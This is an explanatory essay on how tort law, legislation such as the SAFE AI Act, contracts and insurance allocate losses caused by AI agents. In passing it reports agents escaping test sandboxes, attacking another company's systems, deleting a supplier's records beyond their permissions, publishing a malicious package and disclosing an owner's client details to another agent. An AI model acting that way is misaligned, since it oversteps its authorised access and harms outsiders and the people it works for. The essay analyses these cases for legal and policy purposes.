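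Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he starts from the rules for dynamite and tigers, which compensate victims even when the defendant took reasonable precautions. His underlying reason is that developers gain from building risky systems while outsiders bear much of the risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he argues that liability deals with this problem directly. He was responding to scholars who thought lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrived.

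In the earlier example, monitoring cost more than it saved, so under negligence law the developer could reasonably skip it, leaving strangers with an uncompensated expected loss of $400,000. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that loss. The monitoring would still not be worth buying, but the developer would have a reason, which negligence law does not give it, to cancel a test that was worth only $300,000.

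The same logic breaks down for disasters. A company that causes a trillion-dollar loss can't pay for it, and after a sufficiently bad one there may be no court to hear the claim. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victim lost, in smaller cases that came close to something worse. In simplified form:

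punitive damages = (chance of disaster × size of disaster) ÷ chance of the smaller harm

As an invented example, suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million break-in and a separate one-in-ten-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100,000. If a break-in happens, the developer pays $5 million to compensate the victim, plus $10 million in punitive damages, which is the $100,000 divided by the 1% chance of a break-in. Before the test, the developer's expected liability is therefore 1% of $15 million, or $150,000, which equals the expected harm from both risks.

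Claude Mythos 5's malicious package is the kind of case Weil has in mind. Its victims seem to have been security vendors with modest losses, but an ordinary company could have installed it too. Nobody could sue over a near miss, though, because a claim still requires a loss.

American law would have to change a good deal. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. Punitive damages in the example are twice the compensation, which is within that limit. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, they would be $100 million, or twenty times the compensation. No one can measure such small probabilities reliably, so the two sides' experts might differ by enough to move the award from one figure to the other.

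*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the paper, attributes most objections to people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the proposal could become law. Some practical objections don't depend on either doubt.

Weil and colleagues accept that insurers may be unable to cover claims in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Collecting the cost through smaller cases would help. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines Weil's current framework, which would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. But California does not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so that rule would have to change too. If a developer still could not find cover, Weil could argue that the risk was too large to take, though critics would respond that insurers had merely lacked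 the data to price it.

Strict liability could also put small developers out of business, while the largest ones could pay and continue. The factors for abnormally dangerous activities offer some protection, since a start-up that adapts a model to read invoices is not doing anything abnormal. A small company testing autonomous hacking would not be protected, and it shouldn't be, because it can do as much damage as a rich company and is less able to pay for it. Open-source developers have a stronger objection, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model once they publish it, and strict liability might make them liable for what other people do with it for years. Supporters of strict liability could reply that giving up control is itself a risky choice, but it would be unfair to apply that reasoning to someone who released a small, weak model. A capability threshold for strict liability would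 address this better than an exemption for all open-source software.

Users might take less care if developers always paid. PocketOS, for example, would have had less reason to worry about the token in its files if Anthropic or Anysphere had been liable for any loss. The usual answer is to reduce a careless claimant's damages and keep careless deployers liable for negligence, which preserves most of users' reason to be careful. But courts would then have to examine users' conduct, so strict liability would be slower and more expensive than its supporters hope.

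Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making disasters less likely. Weil accepts this danger, and would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to reduce the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. A developer would owe them if its agents had repeatedly escaped, but not if it had failed to fix a typing error in a customer's invoice. This limit is sensible, but to apply it, a court would have to know which precautions prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

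Strict liability also poses a problem for safety tests, which benefit people who don't pay for them. A company that discovers a dangerous ability before release protects everyone, but strict liability would make it pay for accidents during the test without rewarding it for that protection. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are publicly funded largely for this reason. Governments could fund more such tests, or a legislature could reduce punitive damages for developers that share their results.

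### The SAFE AI Act

Members of Congress have begun to write bills with provisions that sound like strict liability. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act is broader. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections.

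*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the bill's liability rules ambitious because they would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under these rules, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying the attack on Hugging Face was unintended. The rules also seem to fit agents that escape from tests much better than product liability does, because they don't require a sale. PocketOS might benefit less, because a company that deploys the agent itself may not count as a third party.

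Other proposals for agents would limit liability instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that would give companies immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits. The appeal is that immunity could make companies more open, since fear of lawsuits gives them a reason to keep quiet. But it would leave a company like Hugging Face to pay for someone else's accident unless a fund compensated it. Tucker reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers he opposed a "liability exemption" for AI labs.

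The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, Maloy. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the act's sponsors will almost certainly have to pursue it in the next one. President Trump, who could veto it, has resisted calls for greater oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider time the act's biggest problem. The power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect 18 months later. Even if it became law in January 2027, much of it would not apply until July 2028.

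## How contracts and insurance divide the loss

Contracts and insurance often determine who finally pays the damages a court awards to a victim. A deployer that loses in court may be able to recover part of the money from the agent's supplier or from an insurer.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a certain kind of claim. A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. An exclusion removes a type of loss from a contract or insurance policy.

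### What the providers' terms say

Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also found that a disclaimer in Anthropic's terms for software developers leaves the customer with the risk of errors in automated actions.

In the standard business terms they published in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud each capped their liability at roughly the fees the customer had paid over the previous year. OpenAI capped its liability to consumers at $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater, while Anthropic counted only six months' fees. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

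All three companies promised to indemnify business customers against claims that a model or its output infringed intellectual property. That promise does not help a customer whose agent has deleted a supplier's records. Anthropic and OpenAI also required business customers to indemnify them against some claims, including those over products the customers had built on the models. If a victim sues the developer, the developer may therefore bring its own claim against the deployer.

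Large customers can often negotiate better terms, and they have new terms to request. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) warned in April that most vendor agreements did not anticipate a model that exceeds its user's instructions or reads data nobody gave it. Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking whether suppliers must notify customers of incidents that spread from the supplier's systems to theirs. A contract can also specify who checks a test environment's internet connection, the point on which Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other.

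In 2025 California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury to the other party, and California courts generally refuse to enforce releases from gross negligence. A deployer might escape a liability cap by showing that the provider ignored clear warnings about the agent, but ordinary carelessness would not be enough.

None of these terms binds an injured outsider, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. The provider's cap limits what the deployer can recover, but a provider that was itself negligent, or is strictly liable for a defective product, may still owe the outsider the full loss. The position is more complicated if the outsider is also a customer of the same provider. If a company that uses Claude were attacked by another firm's Claude agent, Anthropic might argue that its cap applied. A court would probably reject that argument if the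 attack had nothing to do with the victim's own use of Claude.

### Following a $5 million loss

Suppose a wholesaler's agent is clearing out old orders when it gets into a supplier's system and wipes the supplier's records. The supplier loses $5 million, and a court holds the wholesaler liable for all of it. The wholesaler has a good claim against the agent's provider for breach of contract, but the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, $100,000. The wholesaler's insurer refuses to pay because the policy excludes losses caused by AI. The wholesaler therefore bears the remaining $4.9 million.

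Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these terms and leaves the rest alone.

| Terms | Provider pays | Insurer pays | Wholesaler pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | $0.1m | $0 | $4.9m |
| Provider's cap is $2 million | $2m | $0 | $3m |
| Insurer covers AI losses up to $3 million | $0.1m | $3m | $1.9m |
| Provider gives a full, uncapped indemnity | $5m | $0 | $0 |

The supplier is owed $5 million in every row, but it may not receive that much. If the wholesaler has only $1.5 million and no other creditors, the supplier gets $1.6 million under the original terms and loses $3.4 million. With $3 million of insurance, it gets $4.6 million. The wholesaler loses everything it has in both cases, so the insurance protects the supplier more.

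The supplier could also sue the provider. Suppose the court finds the wholesaler and the provider equally at fault, and each pays the supplier $2.5 million. The cap does not reduce the provider's payment. But if the wholesaler had agreed to indemnify the provider against such claims, the provider could demand its $2.5 million back, and the wholesaler would again bear the whole loss. American courts usually want very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, so the provider might not succeed.

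### Policies written before agents

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered losses from it by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" coverage to the "silent cyber" coverage of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had not priced in. Insurers then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

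In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG4047, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines widely enough to include a system that writes code. Courts in many states read "arising out of" broadly, so the exclusion might apply even if AI played only a minor part.

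For most agents, this exclusion matters less than it seems. General liability policies mainly cover bodily injury and damage to tangible property, and under their standard wording electronic data is not tangible property. These policies therefore seldom covered a deleted database even before the exclusion. The exclusion would matter far more to a factory whose agent controls machinery.

Losses from software agents are more likely to fall under cyber policies or professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in work for clients. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* sorts sample losses between the two. In one example, an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, describes its owner's working patterns and current clients to another agent. The Society lists that loss under both kinds of policy, so two insurers could each argue that the other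 should pay.

A typical cyber policy is written to cover losses from a security event, such as a hacker getting in or an employee stealing data. An agent can cause a loss without one, because it may be using access that the company deliberately gave it (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). In the PocketOS case, which opens Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), nobody broke in and the token was valid. Some cyber policies also cover "system failure", meaning an outage with no attacker, and a company in PocketOS's position would have a much better claim under one of those.

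Reports differ on whether insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing. Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a financial interest in this gap in cover. Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording, not adding exclusions. Both could be right, since the new standard exclusions are for general liability policies rather than cyber policies. However, some cyber insurers are discussing excluding losses that a single model causes at many companies, and some may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

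Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL also sell dedicated AI policies, which cover specific risks such as poor model performance, false output or intellectual property infringement. A deployer worried about an agent breaking into a stranger's computers would need to check that its policy covers that risk too.

### When the insured's own agent attacks someone else

The victim of such an attack has a fairly ordinary insurance claim. An intruder entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and the fact that it was software should make little difference to coverage under a cyber policy. QBE, a large insurer, says its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

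Coverage is less certain for the company that ran the agent. Cyber policies usually cover claims by outsiders when a failure of the insured company's security caused the harm, for example when a hacker uses its computers to spread malware. If the company's own agent did the damage, the insurer can argue that nobody breached the company's security. The company can reply that the agent exceeded its permissions and so used the company's systems without authority. That reply is stronger if the agent escaped a sandbox than if it had open internet access.

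Policies also tend to exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and California law bars insurers from paying for an insured's own wilful acts. But an employer can usually insure against liability for an employee's wilful act, and a company whose agent attacked someone without orders should be treated no worse. Professional liability cover may not help, because the victim is a stranger to the company and an internal test isn't work for a client. In 2026, a company's cover for its own agent's attack still depended on how its policy defined an attack, and a prudent deployer would ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether it was covered.

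Insurers can also make cover depend on precautions. Weil and colleagues propose premiums linked to safety standards and certification, much as car insurers give discounts to safe drivers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, audits agents against its own standard and offers insurance to companies whose agents pass.

Such conditions encourage care but can leave a careless deployer without cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the manufacturer had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. A deployer runs a similar risk if it tells its insurer that a person approves every deletion and later switches off the approval step. Insurers must also choose the right conditions. According to Kenneally, standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents.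 If that is even roughly true, insurers won't learn much about an agent from a questionnaire about passwords and firewalls.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its public share-offering document, filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it could face claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn over harm caused by autonomous agents (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). It also said that the law had not settled whether AI systems are products or services. It warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

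An earlier version was more specific about contracts. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic thought customers and users might bring claims over rogue agents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reported that the company's liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims. Anthropic was also unsure when an agent's act would legally bind whoever deployed it. A deployer could therefore end up disputing an unwanted purchase with the seller and the liability cap with Anthropic.

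Anthropic said in its October filing that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted by Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities.

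A deployer that reads the filing has little reason to assume that Anthropic or its insurer will pay for a very large loss. But the filing is not a forecast or an admission that Anthropic would be liable. Companies selling shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out.

### Whether insurance should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory insurance is that some people who cause harm can't pay for it. In the earlier example, the supplier lost $3.4 million because the wholesaler ran out of money. Weil and colleagues compare compulsory insurance to car insurance, which guarantees victims a minimum of protection regardless of the driver's wealth. Insurers also have a reason to inspect agents before anything goes wrong, because they have to pay claims.

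In 2020 the European Parliament proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. The Commission left that requirement out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed two years later.

Insurers have few past losses from which to set a price. Suppose an insurer has watched 300 similar agents for a year without a single claim. It can be 95% confident only that an agent's yearly chance of a claim is below about 1%. If a claim would cost $5 million, the fair premium could be anything from almost nothing to $50,000. More years of data would normally narrow that range, but developers replace their models so often that last year's record may be of little use in predicting this year's claims.

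One faulty model can also cause many losses at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, would expect to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay $20 million or less in more than 99% of years, so it can plan for a bad year. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in a hundred. The average is still $10 million, but most insurers could not survive the bad year. An insurer could reduce this risk by insuring customers who use different models, although Weil and colleagues expect a handful of developers to supply most agents.

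The largest losses may be too large for any private insurer to cover. Munich Re estimated that the cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Claims Journal. A $200 billion disaster would be more than 13 times that amount.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident at any reactor, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at roughly that amount. A similar fund for AI would give developers a reason to care about one another's safety. It would also make careful developers help pay for the harm careless ones cause, and victims of a larger disaster would depend on Congress for the rest of their compensation.

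Compulsory cover for smaller losses is easier to defend. A law could require businesses whose agents can spend money or act on outsiders' systems to carry, say, $5 million of cover, and leave catastrophes to other rules. Insurers could price this cover much more easily, though they would still need to limit how many customers relied on one model. The law would also have to ban exclusions like CG4047 from the compulsory part of the policy, or a deployer could comply by buying insurance that doesn't cover anything its agent does.
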